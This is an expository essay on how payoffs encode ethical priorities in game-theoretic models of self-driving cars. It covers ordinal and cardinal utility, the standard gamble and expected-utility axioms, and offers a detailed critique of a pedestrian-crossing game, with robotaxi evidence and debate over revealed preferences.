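# Ethical preferences as payoffs in autonomous vehicle decision models: what the order of the numbers says and when their size matters

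## What a payoff is and what its numbers can mean

A self-driving vehicle has to choose between manoeuvres whose results are not fully predictable. Many models of that choice assign a number, which game theorists call a payoff, to each possible outcome and have the vehicle take the manoeuvre that does best by those numbers. In work on vehicle ethics, payoffs have to cover both ordinary harms and expenses, such as injury, medical care and liability, and moral priorities, such as whether people in the street come before people in the car. Economists and philosophers worked out what such numbers can express well before anyone proposed using them in vehicles. What they can express depends largely on whether only their order carries information or their spacing does too.

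In *Bayesian Game-Theoretic Modeling of Pedestrian-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction* (2026), Yoo and Slavkovik model a pedestrian who steps illegally into the path of a vehicle. The vehicle may be outsider-first, giving priority to people in the street, or insider-first, giving priority to its occupants. Both get −0.1 for a possible collision. For yielding to the pedestrian, the outsider-first vehicle gets 0 and the insider-first vehicle gets −0.2. So the outsider-first vehicle prefers yielding to risking a collision, and the insider-first vehicle prefers the reverse. These rankings depend only on the order of the numbers, but Yoo and Slavkovik describe their payoffs as cardinal, meaning that the numbers express the strength of a preference as well as its direction. What, then, would change if the −0.1 were −50? *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review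 of ways to make devices behave ethically, similarly asks about game-theoretic vehicle models why hitting a pedestrian should have the value −1 and injuring one −0.5.

### Players, actions and equilibria

Martin Osborne's *An introduction to game theory* (2002) explains most of the game theory terms used here. A player is anyone or anything that makes a decision in the model. In a street crossing, the players are the pedestrian and the vehicle. An action is something a player can choose, such as Go or Stop. An outcome is the result of all the players' choices. For example, if the pedestrian goes and the vehicle stops, she gets across the road and it loses a few seconds. A payoff function gives each outcome a number for one player, with higher numbers for outcomes the player ranks better. A pedestrian's payoff function would put an unhindered crossing above a wait at the kerb, and the wait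 above a collision. The cost function in a vehicle's planning software is a payoff function with the sign reversed, because the planner looks for the lowest number. The reward that engineers use to train a learning system is also a payoff, given in parts during the trip.

An action is dominant if it gives a player the best payoff whatever the others do. Driving on is dominant for the insider-first vehicle. The vehicle gains by driving on if the pedestrian waits, and its payoffs still rank a possible collision above yielding if she steps out.

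Most players have no such action, so their best choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Suppose the pedestrian goes and an outsider-first vehicle stops. She would gain nothing by waiting for a stationary car, and the car would gain nothing by driving at her, so the pair is an equilibrium. In his 2000 draft, Osborne explains that an equilibrium requires each player to do the best she can given her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs to be correct. Traffic is rather close to the setting he suggests imagining, in which players are drawn at random from large populations each time and learn how a typical opponent behaves without getting to know any particular one.

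Some games have no pure equilibrium, in which each player settles on a single action. Osborne's example is Matching Pennies, in which two people each show one side of a coin, and one wants the sides to match while the other wants them to differ. The same is true when a police car can watch only one of two roads and a speeding driver must pick one of them, because whichever roads they choose, one of them would rather switch. In a mixed equilibrium, the players choose at random, with probabilities such that nobody can raise her average payoff by choosing differently. If the two roads are alike, the police and the driver each take either road half the time. Checking a pure equilibrium only requires comparing payoffs to see which is higher, but checking a mixed one requires multiplying payoffs by probabilities and adding them up, and that sum has no meaning for some kinds of payoff.

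### Payoffs that carry only an order

Osborne assumes that a decision-maker, given any two options, knows which she prefers or knows that she is indifferent, and that if she prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c*, she prefers *a* to *c*. He doesn't restrict what she cares about, so her preferences can include the welfare of other people, and a payoff function can therefore represent a moral priority. In one of his exercises, a person values each unit of her own income as much as two units of someone else's. Her payoff can be her own income plus half of the other person's. If she gets 1 and the other person gets 4, her payoff is 3; a split of 2 and 1 gives 2.5, and a split of 3 and 0 gives 3. She is therefore indifferent between the first and third splits and prefers both to the second. The weight of one half is a moral judgement, and it determines this order. The payoffs only represent the order,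 so replacing 3 with 1 and 2.5 with 0 would represent her preferences equally well.

On this account, a payoff function *u* represents a person's preferences if *u(a)* is greater than *u(b)* exactly when she prefers *a* to *b*. Such payoffs are ordinal, meaning that any change to the numbers that keeps their ranking (an order-preserving transformation) leaves their meaning the same. For example, payoffs of 0, 1 and 100 for *a*, *b* and *c* represent the same preferences as 0, 100 and 101. Osborne therefore warns against concluding from the first set that the person likes *c* far more than the other two and hardly cares which of those she gets. He thinks "preference indicator function" would have been a better name. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the economist's model of choice, illustrates this with a person who lists her options on lined paper, with better ones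 on higher rows and ties on the same row. She can then number the rows however she likes, as long as the numbers rise with the rows.

The outsider-first vehicle's most preferred outcome is a clear road because the pedestrian has waited. One modeller could assign 1 to the clear road, 0 to yielding and −0.1 to a possible collision. Another could assign 1, 0 and −1000. If the payoffs are ordinal, both have described the same vehicle, and a reader who finds the second one more humane is giving the size of the numbers a meaning it doesn't have.

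Even ranking outcomes can be hard when they involve harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) doubts that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. Some economists avoid the difficulty by identifying preference with choice, so that whatever a person ends up doing settles the comparison. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that one option is better, and a person may lack that judgement. A vehicle also always ends up doing something, so its software will behave as if its designers had a settled view on whether a cyclist's broken arm is worse than a passenger's concussion, even if they have none.

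The second demand, that preferences should not run in a circle, has a well-known defence. Someone who prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* should be willing to pay a small fee for each swap to the option she prefers, and after three swaps she holds what she started with and has lost three fees. For a finite list of outcomes, an ordinal payoff function exists exactly when the ranking is complete and free of such circles. If a panel's moral judgements are circular, no choice of numbers will represent them, because numbers cannot be ordered in a circle, and somebody has to revise a judgement first.

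### How gambles fix the spacing

Ordinal payoffs are not enough when an action has more than one possible result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who ranks three holidays, from worst to best, as Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. She might find Bangkok nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam, and her ranking would be the same. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in their 1944 book, proposed using gambles to measure such differences in how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

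This procedure is now called the standard gamble. The modeller offers the traveller a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varies the chance of Cardiff until she does not mind which she gets. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her scale of preference. The modeller chooses the numbers for Amsterdam and Cardiff freely, and the traveller's answer then fixes the number for Bangkok. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

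On the outsider-first vehicle's scale, a possible collision is 0, a clear road is 1, and yielding falls between them. The vehicle's designers would have to say what chance of a possible collision makes driving on exactly as acceptable as yielding. If they say one in ten, yielding gets 0.9; if they say one in a thousand, it gets 0.999.

All this assumes that the agent judges a gamble by its expected payoff, the average of the payoffs of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified this by starting from preferences between gambles and working out what conditions those preferences must meet for expected payoffs to describe them. They kept the two earlier axioms, applying them to gambles as well as to sure outcomes, and added two new ones. Under the earlier axioms, the agent can compare any two options, and her preferences do not form a cycle.

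Under the continuity axiom, if an agent ranks three options worst, middle and best, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one. If she strictly prefers each option to the one below it, the chance of the worst in that mixture must lie between 0 and 1, but it can be any such value, whether one in ten or one in a billion. The axiom rules out an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for a modest gain. Many people feel that way about death, and say they would accept no probability of dying in return for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, though crossing carries some small chance of death. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* expresses more doubt. It describes a man who refuses every lottery between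 a hundred dollars and slow fatal torture if he can have ten dollars for certain, and asks whether he is really irrational. (The chapter also uses "continuity" for a condition on ordinal rankings, which any finite list of outcomes satisfies automatically. The condition on gambles can be violated with only three outcomes.) A vehicle programmed never to accept any added chance of killing someone to save time would violate the axiom on every trip, and absolute rules of that kind need separate treatment.

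The fourth axiom is independence. If two gambles share the same chance of the same outcome, the agent's preference between them should depend only on how they differ. For example, if two manoeuvres each have a 20% chance of ending in the same harmless stop, a planner that satisfies the axiom will rank them by what happens in the other 80% of cases. People violate the axiom systematically, as the French economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s. In one version of his problem, one of a hundred tickets is drawn. Option one pays $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. Option two pays nothing on one ticket, $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on the remaining 66. Many people choose the sure $2,400. When the prize on those 66 tickets is removed from both options, many of the same people switch to option two, although the only change was to a part the options had in common. No assignment of payoffs to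 the sums of money gives both choices the higher expected payoff. The usual explanation is that people value certainty for its own sake, and a designer could easily feel the same about a manoeuvre that is certain to hurt nobody.

With the axioms granted, the payoffs can be built up in a few steps.

1. Give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0.
2. For every other outcome, continuity guarantees a chance of the best (against the worst) at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and the outcome. Use that chance as the outcome's payoff.
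3. Take any more complicated gamble and replace each outcome in it with the best-or-worst gamble that matches it. Independence ensures that the agent is indifferent to the replacement.
4. What remains is a gamble whose prizes are gambles. The ordinary rules of probability collapse it into a single chance of the best outcome. (This needs a further assumption, that the agent does not care about the number of draws along the way.)
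5. Of two gambles, the agent prefers the one with the larger chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the same number as the expected payoff.

If a clear road has a payoff of 1, yielding 0.9 and a possible collision 0, then a manoeuvre that ends half the time in yielding and half the time on a clear road has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. The vehicle should be indifferent between that manoeuvre and one with a 95% chance of a clear road and a 5% chance of a possible collision.

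Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved the converse, so preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some payoff function, ranking gambles by expected payoff, matches those preferences. That function is unique except for its zero point and its unit. For a human agent, the numbers summarise preferences that already exist. An engineer starts with the numbers, which commit the vehicle to a ranking of gambles, including many she never considered.

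### Which changes to the numbers are harmless

Payoffs obtained in this way are cardinal, which means that ratios of differences between them are meaningful and only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely. An affine transformation, which multiplies all of one agent's payoffs by a positive number and adds a constant, can change the zero and the unit but preserves these ratios. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* compares such payoffs with temperature, whose zero and unit are arbitrary in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. The step from 10 °C to 30 °C is twice the step from 10 °C to 20 °C on either scale, although 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C.

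Such a change alters no choice. If every payoff *u* becomes *ku + m*, with *k* positive, the expected payoff of every action also becomes *k* times its old value plus *m*, because the probabilities add up to 1. The best action therefore stays best. Other order-preserving transformations can change which action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two even-chance gambles, one with payoffs of 2 and 4 and the other with payoffs of 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first is better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four payoffs in the same order, but the second average becomes 5, which makes the second gamble better. Multiplying the original payoffs by 4 and adding 1 gives averages of 13 and 11, so the first is still better.

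The same thing happens at a crossing. Suppose the outsider-first vehicle assigns a 10% chance to the pedestrian stepping out, and the clear road has a payoff of 1. The 1 is illustrative, because Yoo and Slavkovik rank the clear road highest but give it no number in their example.

| Clear road | Yielding | Possible collision | Expected payoff of driving on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.89 | Go |
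| 15 | 5 | 4 | 13.9 | Go |
| 1 | 0 | −20 | −1.1 | Stop |

The second row is the first multiplied by 10 with 5 added, and the vehicle behaves identically. The third row has the same order as the other two, but the vehicle behaves differently. A vehicle that looked only at the worst result of each action would have stopped in every row, because finding the worst result requires only the order of the numbers. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* describes the "Rawlsian" models (after the philosopher John Rawls) as working this way.

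The standard gamble can also be reversed to find how likely the pedestrian must be to step out before the vehicle prefers to yield. This break-even chance is the difference in payoff between clear road and yielding, divided by the difference between clear road and possible collision. It is 10/11, or about 91%, in the first two rows and 1/21, or just under 5%, in the third. Few people would say that a vehicle puts outsiders first if it drives on when a pedestrian is 90% likely to step in front of it, yet its payoffs include the 0 and −0.1 of the original example. If the clear road were worth 0.001 instead of 1, the break-even chance would fall to about 1%.

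The example gives each vehicle two numbers, and an affine transformation can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. If there are no other outcomes on the scale, 0 and −0.1 therefore show only what 0 and −50 would show, that one outcome ranks above the other. Payoffs have cardinal meaning only when the scale includes at least three outcomes. The outsider-first vehicle's 0 also can't be compared directly with the insider-first vehicle's −0.2, because multiplying all of the insider-first vehicle's payoffs by ten would turn −0.2 into −2 without changing what that vehicle does. Comparing the two figures requires a reason to put both vehicles on a single scale, and the gambles do not provide one.

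People often miss a change of zero point because it looks like tidying. In *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Yew (2021) imagine a car with four possible actions that are certain to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people. They define the cost of an action as the number of deaths above the unavoidable minimum, which subtracts 5 from each figure and leaves 0, 4, 0 and 2. The gap between the second action and the fourth is still two deaths, and a car that minimises expected cost will choose as it did before. But the ratios change, because the second action now has twice the cost of the fourth even though 9 is not twice 7. Anyone who concludes that the second action is "twice as bad" is relying on a ratio that depends on where zero was set.

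The subtraction is safe within one situation. Naumov and Yew normalise the costs separately in each state of the world, so that some action always has cost 0 and an agent with no tolerance for sacrifice still has a permissible action. This works for their purpose of identifying permissible actions, but a planner that looks further ahead could not use the same costs as they stand, because the zero can be moved freely only in the total over the whole course of events. A street on which at least five people must die and an empty street both offer an action with cost 0, so a car choosing which street to enter could not use these costs to tell them apart. Rewards in a learning system need similar care. Adding 1 to the reward at every step raises the total more for a long trip than for a short one, so the system may learn to dawdle.

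### Two readings of a cardinal payoff

Standard gambles give the spacing of payoffs a definite meaning, but there is disagreement, covered in a later section, about whether the spacing means anything more. Yoo and Slavkovik take cardinal payoffs to express intensity of preference. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* likewise holds that utility indicates intensity as well as order once the axioms for gambles are in place. However, the numbers are derived from an agent's willingness to take risks, and nobody asked her how much better one outcome was than another.

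On the risk reading, cardinal payoffs represent which gambles an agent would accept, and no further fact about value. If the payoffs are 0 for a possible collision, 0.9 for yielding and 1 for a clear road, the vehicle will accept up to a one-in-ten chance of a possible collision, with a clear road otherwise, rather than yield.

On the intensity reading, the difference between two payoffs measures how much better one outcome is than the other, and gambles are a way to find this out. The same 0.9 then means that the difference in value between yielding and a possible collision is nine times the difference between a clear road and yielding, which is why the one-in-ten gamble is acceptable.

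## Turning moral priorities into an order of outcomes

Both readings assume that the outcomes are already in the right order. A designer usually starts from a sentence such as "this vehicle protects its passengers first". To turn it into an order, she lists every outcome the players' choices can produce, ranks the outcomes separately for each player, and writes each ranking as a chain of inequalities. Then she puts each inequality back into words and checks that it matches the original sentence. In the crossing game, this check reveals several inequalities whose meaning differs noticeably from their labels.

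### The crossing game in letters

Yoo's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from an Economics Perspective*, first set out the game. The pedestrian and the vehicle each choose Go or Stop once, without seeing the other's choice, so there are four outcomes. Each outcome is labeled with two letters, the first for the pedestrian's payoff and the second for the vehicle's.

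| | Vehicle goes | Vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | *a*, *b* (possible collision) | *c*, *d* (she crosses, the vehicle yields) |
| **Pedestrian stops** | *e*, *f* (she waits, the vehicle drives past) | *g*, *h* (both wait) |

The table serves for the outsider-first vehicle, the insider-first vehicle and a default vehicle, which pedestrians know will always stop for them. Leaving aside a change that Yoo makes when the pedestrian meets the default vehicle, the rankings are:

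- pedestrian: *c* > *e* = *g* > *a*
- default and outsider-first vehicles: *f* > *d* = *h* > *b*
- insider-first vehicle: *f* > *b* > *d* = *h*

Read back in words, they come to this:

| Relation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* > *e* | The pedestrian would rather cross in front of a yielding vehicle than wait. |
| *e* = *g* | If she waits, she doesn't care whether the vehicle drives past or stops too. |
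| *g* > *a* | She would rather wait than risk a collision. |
| *f* > *d* | A clear road is better for the vehicle than yielding. |
| *d* = *h* | A stop that lets her cross is worth the same as a stop for nothing. |
| *h* > *b* (default, outsider-first) | Even a stop for nothing is better than a possible collision. |
| *f* > *b* (insider-first) | A clear road is better than a possible collision. |
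| *b* > *d* (insider-first) | A possible collision with the pedestrian is better than stopping to let her cross. |

The equalities are also claims. In real traffic, *e* = *g* would be odd, because a pedestrian who finds a stationary car in front of her can usually cross a second later. It is tolerable here only because the game leaves out anything that happens afterwards.

The equality *d* = *h* has more moral content. A vehicle designed to value the pedestrian's getting across would rank *d* above *h*. Yoo suggests that the outsider-first vehicle could have *d* ≥ *h*, which would be the only difference between its ranking and the default vehicle's. For simplicity, Yoo then sets *d* equal to *h* for both vehicles. This gives them the same ranking, although the analysis still treats them as different vehicles that produce different traffic. "Outsider-first" then means only that the vehicle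 would rather stop than risk hitting someone, which most people would expect of any driver.

The top left cell is also less definite than the other three. If both players go, the result may be a death, a bruise or a near miss, so *b* is a payoff for a mixture of results, and ranking it against *d* requires some idea of what the mixture contains. Two designers who agreed on every moral question could still rank *b* and *d* differently if one had in mind a shuttle at walking pace and the other a van at 50 km/h. Listing near miss, minor injury and death as separate outcomes would show whether the designers disagree about ethics or about what is likely to happen when both players go.

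### What "protects its passengers" comes to

The insider-first vehicle is supposed to protect its passengers, a priority expressed as *b* > *d*, but none of the four outcomes involves harm to a passenger. Passengers lose a few seconds if the vehicle stops, and may be in a car that hits someone if it drives on. A passenger who cared only about her own safety would have no evident reason to prefer driving on.

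Yoo seems to have worked backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the inequality. In the dissertation, Yoo argues that this vehicle gives priority to passengers, so Go is its dominant strategy, and *d* and *h* therefore become its lowest payoffs. In their workshop paper, Yoo and Slavkovik add the reason that the vehicle treats the delay of yielding as worse than the risk of a non-severe collision.

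That preference is coherent, but it concerns time. An accurate label would be "puts its passengers' time before a pedestrian's risk of minor injury". The restriction to minor injury is also doubtful. The outcome that gives the vehicle *b* gives the pedestrian *a*, her worst payoff, and Yoo and Slavkovik go on to consider what happens as *a* becomes increasingly negative while the vehicle's ranking stays the same. A collision can keep getting worse for her without becoming severe for the vehicle only if *b* leaves out her injuries.

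Yoo and Slavkovik give a second defence in a footnote. They say that the model covers only dilemmas in which a collision is unavoidable, and that on ordinary roads the insider-first vehicle would yield at marked crossings and traffic lights. The table doesn't fit this description. If the pedestrian goes and the vehicle stops, she gets *c*, her best payoff, because she has crossed unharmed. The vehicle can therefore avoid the collision by stopping. Yoo and Slavkovik define a dilemma as a situation where every choice causes certain harm, so in a real dilemma the right-hand column would have to contain some harm as well.

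A later chapter of the dissertation makes this even harder to defend. Yoo proposes there that both types of vehicle should aim to brake in a straight line when a dilemma arises, arguing that swerving is less predictable and leads to impacts at higher speed. It is hard to see how a vehicle with that goal could also have Go as its dominant strategy.

The label can be given a proper meaning by adding the outcome that is missing. Suppose the vehicle can end up with a short delay and nobody hurt, with the pedestrian hurt, or with a passenger hurt. Then the two moral priorities would be:

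- insider-first: short delay > pedestrian hurt > passenger hurt
- outsider-first: short delay > passenger hurt > pedestrian hurt

Both vehicles now stop for a pedestrian whenever stopping is safe, and they differ only when somebody has to be hurt. The insider-first list would suit an example from Yoo and Slavkovik, a carjacking in which the vehicle should protect the people inside. If someone steps into the road to stop the car and attack its occupants, stopping may lead to the worst outcome on that list, and driving on really would protect the passengers. But the designer then needs a list that treats stopping for a carjacker and stopping for a person late for a bus as different outcomes. With only *b* and *d*, the vehicle has to treat both people alike.

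Yoo and Slavkovik also label the pedestrian risk-neutral towards outsider-first vehicles and risk-averse towards insider-first ones. Yet her payoffs *a*, *c*, *e* and *g* are the same whichever vehicle is coming. She has more reason to be careful in front of an insider-first vehicle because she expects it to keep going, and this would be true even if her attitude to risk never changed.

### A belief inside a payoff

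With the default vehicle, an expectation gets into the payoffs themselves. Designers have programmed this vehicle to stop for pedestrians in every situation, so Yoo reasons that no collision can happen and sets *a* equal to *c*. The pedestrian's ranking becomes *c* = *a* > *e* = *g*, and the result is what Yoo calls the "No Chicken" game:

| | Default vehicle goes | Default vehicle stops |
|---|---|---|
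| **Pedestrian goes** | *c*, *b* | *c*, *d* |
| **Pedestrian stops** | *e*, *f* | *g*, *h* |

Going is now the pedestrian's dominant strategy. The vehicle's best reply is to stop because *d* > *b*, so the predicted outcome is that she goes and it stops.

The problem is in the top left cell, which still describes what happens if both of them go. The vehicle still gets *b* there, its payoff for a possible collision, but the pedestrian gets *c*, her payoff for crossing safely. A payoff should record how good an outcome would be if it happened, however unlikely it is. The calculation accounts for likelihood separately.

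To see what has gone wrong, suppose the pedestrian learns that this car has no brakes, so she is certain that it will go. Her payoff for stepping out is still *c* and her payoff for waiting is *e*. Since *c* > *e*, the model has her step in front of the car.

The repair is simple. Leave the pedestrian's ranking at *c* > *e* = *g* > *a*, as it was for every other vehicle, and take Go off the list of things the default vehicle can do:

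| | Default vehicle stops |
|---|---|
| **Pedestrian goes** | *c*, *d* |
| **Pedestrian stops** | *g*, *h* |

The pedestrian compares *c* with *g* and steps out. This is the same prediction as before, with no change to the payoffs. To allow for failures, the designer can keep both columns and let *q* be the pedestrian's estimate of the chance that the vehicle goes. The value of stepping out is then *qa* + (1 − *q*)*c*, which equals *c* when *q* is zero. As *q* rises, the value falls, and at some point she waits. If *a* equals *c*, the value is *c* for every *q*, so no evidence about the vehicle could make her more careful.

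The mistake doesn't change the prediction, but it matters when someone uses the payoffs for anything else. If an engineer compared two designs by adding up the payoffs of everyone on the street, the totals would include no loss for a pedestrian hit by a default vehicle.

Yoo comes close to the repair in a footnote, which suggests that the same result follows without *a* = *c* if the pedestrian believes every vehicle on the road is outsider-first. This condition rightly concerns her belief about the vehicle, but it isn't quite enough. An outsider-first vehicle prefers driving on to stopping when she waits (*f* > *h*), so if it expects her to wait, it will drive on, and if she expects that, she will wait. The default vehicle has the same payoffs and avoids this outcome only because it cannot choose Go, so it stops whatever it expects her to do.

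### Chicken at the crosswalk

Yoo built the No Chicken table to formalise a prediction by the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball. In the classic game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, sees a similar contest wherever a pedestrian wants to cross and a car is coming. He describes the payoffs in words: the pedestrian would like to cross at once, would accept waiting, and has far more to lose from a collision than the driver. *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, UC Santa Cruz's summary of the study, adds that drivers usually have no interest in running anyone down, but that any given driver may be distracted, drunk or a sociopath. That risk is high enough to make pedestrians on most streets yield even when they have the right of way.

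In letters, the pedestrian's order is *c* > *e* > *a* and the ordinary driver's is *f* > *d* > *b*. Each wants the other to give way but would rather give way than crash. Two arrangements are therefore stable, and custom can settle which one a city gets. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* illustrates this with a street in Rome, where residents walk calmly through traffic that makes tourists hesitate and dash.

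Millard-Ball predicts that custom will stop mattering once most cars drive themselves. Pedestrians will cross "with impunity", provided that cars can see far enough ahead and are slow enough to brake in time. His pedestrian dislikes collisions as much as before, but she crosses because she knows that the car will obey the law and has no driver who could be drunk or distracted. His argument lowers *q* and doesn't need to change *a*, since the condition about braking in time makes sense only if *a* is still bad.

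Millard-Ball also remarks that a good way to win at chicken is to be a sociopath who prefers death to losing. In the crossing game, the insider-first vehicle has this preference, written as *b* > *d*. He assumes that nobody will build such a car.

According to Scientific American, Millard-Ball sees three ways cities might develop. Pedestrians may take over the centre, as in the basic prediction. Governments may respond with fines and fences. A large enough fine pushes *c* below *g*, so that pedestrians wait even for a car that is certain to stop, and a fence removes the pedestrian's option to Go. Or people may keep driving themselves to preserve their advantage at crossings, which would make pedestrians unsure again what an approaching car will do. That uncertainty will also persist as long as human and automated drivers share the road. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars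 into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians who can't tell which cars are automated may go on waiting.

Robotaxis now provide some evidence on this, though little of it is direct. The cars do not behave like default vehicles. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, describes a test by the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler, who recorded more than a dozen Waymo robotaxis driving past while he tried to use a marked crosswalk in San Francisco. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?*, Waymo replied that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and may not stop if the cars beside them don't.

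A collision is still possible. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary notice from the US transport accident investigator. Such crashes seem to be rarer than with human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives the company's own estimate, based on data to the end of 2025, of 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. So a pedestrian who steps in front of a Waymo has good reason to think *q* is small but not zero.

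Whether people are acting on this is harder to establish. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* predicts that they will learn they can cross mid-block without consequence, and that cyclists and delivery drivers will follow. The closest thing to a measurement is a laboratory experiment in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026), in which 27 people each made 20 crossings in front of a real self-driving vehicle. The vehicle chose between full and half speed using a version of chicken in which the players choose again at each step as they approach each other, and a vehicle always keeps some chance of not yielding. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts and the vehicle won 43%.

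For safety, a person on board could cut the power at any moment, and had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing that person, and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. They acted more aggressively because they trusted something to stop the vehicle, which is Millard-Ball's mechanism on a very small scale. However, the conditions were very different from a street, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second and the participants had to place one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them to about the same degree.

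Soni and Fox also estimated how bad a collision was for the participants, measured in seconds of lost time. The best fit was three seconds. They find this surprisingly small, since they would expect something like millions of seconds for a real crash, and they suggest that people were mostly avoiding an uncomfortable closeness to the vehicle. Another possible explanation would make this result similar to *a* = *c*. If the participants were confident that someone would stop the vehicle in time, they would have behaved as though a collision were only slightly bad, however much they feared one. In a model that doesn't include that confidence, its effect would appear as a low penalty for collision.

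### Should payoffs contain morality or record choices?

So far the payoffs have represented a player's preferences, including moral concerns. Some economists object to using preferences to explain choices. The game theorist Ken Binmore holds that payoffs are revealed preferences, which means they summarise choices and do not explain them. If Adam picks one action when another is available, the theorist gives the action he picked a larger number. On this view, it is a mistake to say that he picked it because its number was larger.

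Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts part of this. Binmore separates modelling a game, which includes deciding on the payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. The modeller must put everything that motivates the players, including sympathy and moral commitment, into the payoffs, and may not add a new motive later. Lehtinen thinks this rule is reasonable, and it is useful for vehicle models. Yoo writes that the insider-first vehicle still "cares" for the pedestrian. If it does, *b* should already include that care, and *b* is still above *d*. The assurance that the vehicle would yield at an ordinary crosswalk describes a different game with different payoffs.

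Lehtinen disputes the claim that players' choices in a game can define their payoffs in that same game. One reason is that an observer sees only what happens in equilibrium. Suppose a city has both outsider-first and insider-first vehicles, and pedestrians there always wait. Both kinds of vehicle then always drive past, so an observer could not tell a vehicle with *b* > *d* from one with *d* > *b*, however long they watched.

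The other reason is that players can never choose between all the outcomes. If the pedestrian goes, the vehicle can choose between *b* and *d*. If she waits, it can choose between *f* and *h*. It can never choose between *d* and *h*, because her move determines which of them is available. Similarly, nothing the pedestrian does could reveal that *e* = *g*. Both equalities in the crossing game are therefore assumptions, which Yoo could not have inferred from anyone's behaviour in the game.

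Binmore would answer part of this by asking what Adam does when he already knows the other player's choice, and filling in the payoffs one comparison at a time. Lehtinen replies that Adam doesn't know this while he is playing, so the question concerns a different situation. The reply counts against defining payoffs by choices, but an inspector can still test a vehicle this way by running its software in a simulator with a pedestrian who is certain to keep walking. If the vehicle brakes, *d* is above *b*.

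To infer a preference from a choice, however, she would have to know what the software predicted. Fowler's Waymos drove past him, and a strict record of choices might list that as *b* > *d*. But if the software had predicted that he would wait, the relevant comparison was between *f* and *h*, and even the most considerate vehicle in the model would have driven past. The cars would also have driven past if their cameras had failed to detect him. A more basic difficulty is that the designer must decide on the payoffs before the vehicle exists, and so before it has made any choices. Lehtinen's own view, that payoffs represent preferences, suits her better, though she must still justify the preferences.

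Some people instead doubt that all moral concerns can be put into the payoffs first. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) discuss the trust game. The first player receives, say, $100 and may hand back any part of it. The experimenter triples that amount and gives it to the second player, who may return some of it to the first. If she hands back $50, he gets $150, and if he then returns $75, she finishes with $125. A second player who wanted only money would return nothing, and a first player who foresaw this would hand back nothing. In experiments, people in both roles generally give money.

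Conitzer and colleagues acknowledge that payoffs can already include ordinary altruism, but they think betrayal is a separate consideration. It seems wrong for him to keep all the money because she took a risk that benefited him, and keeping it would betray her. Whether an action is a betrayal depends on what she did earlier and what she could have had otherwise, so the modeller has to do some analysis of the game before settling the moral payoffs.

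Their method solves the game, changes the players' preferences in light of the solution, and solves it again. In the trust game, the second player comes to want the first to get back at least what she gave, unless that would leave him with less than he would have had in the previous solution. The method is defined only for games with two players who can see everything that has happened so far. This excludes Yoo's version of the crossing game, in which the players move at the same time.

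The crossing example becomes more realistic if the vehicle first slows down in plain view. The pedestrian takes this as an invitation and steps out, and the vehicle then either stops or speeds up again. Speeding up now seems worse than never having slowed, even if the risk to the pedestrian is the same, because she relied on what the vehicle did. A designer can handle some of this by splitting outcomes, with one payoff for risking a collision after slowing and a lower one for risking a collision after inviting her to cross. This works if the designer can tell in advance which actions count as an invitation. If that depends on what pedestrians have come to expect, the designer needs payoffs that vary with expectations. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) studies games with such payoffs, called psychological games, and its examples include a vehicle and a pedestrian at a crossing. The payoffs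 in these games explicitly depend on beliefs because people mind having their expectations disappointed. With *a* = *c*, by contrast, the belief was only about whether the collision would happen.

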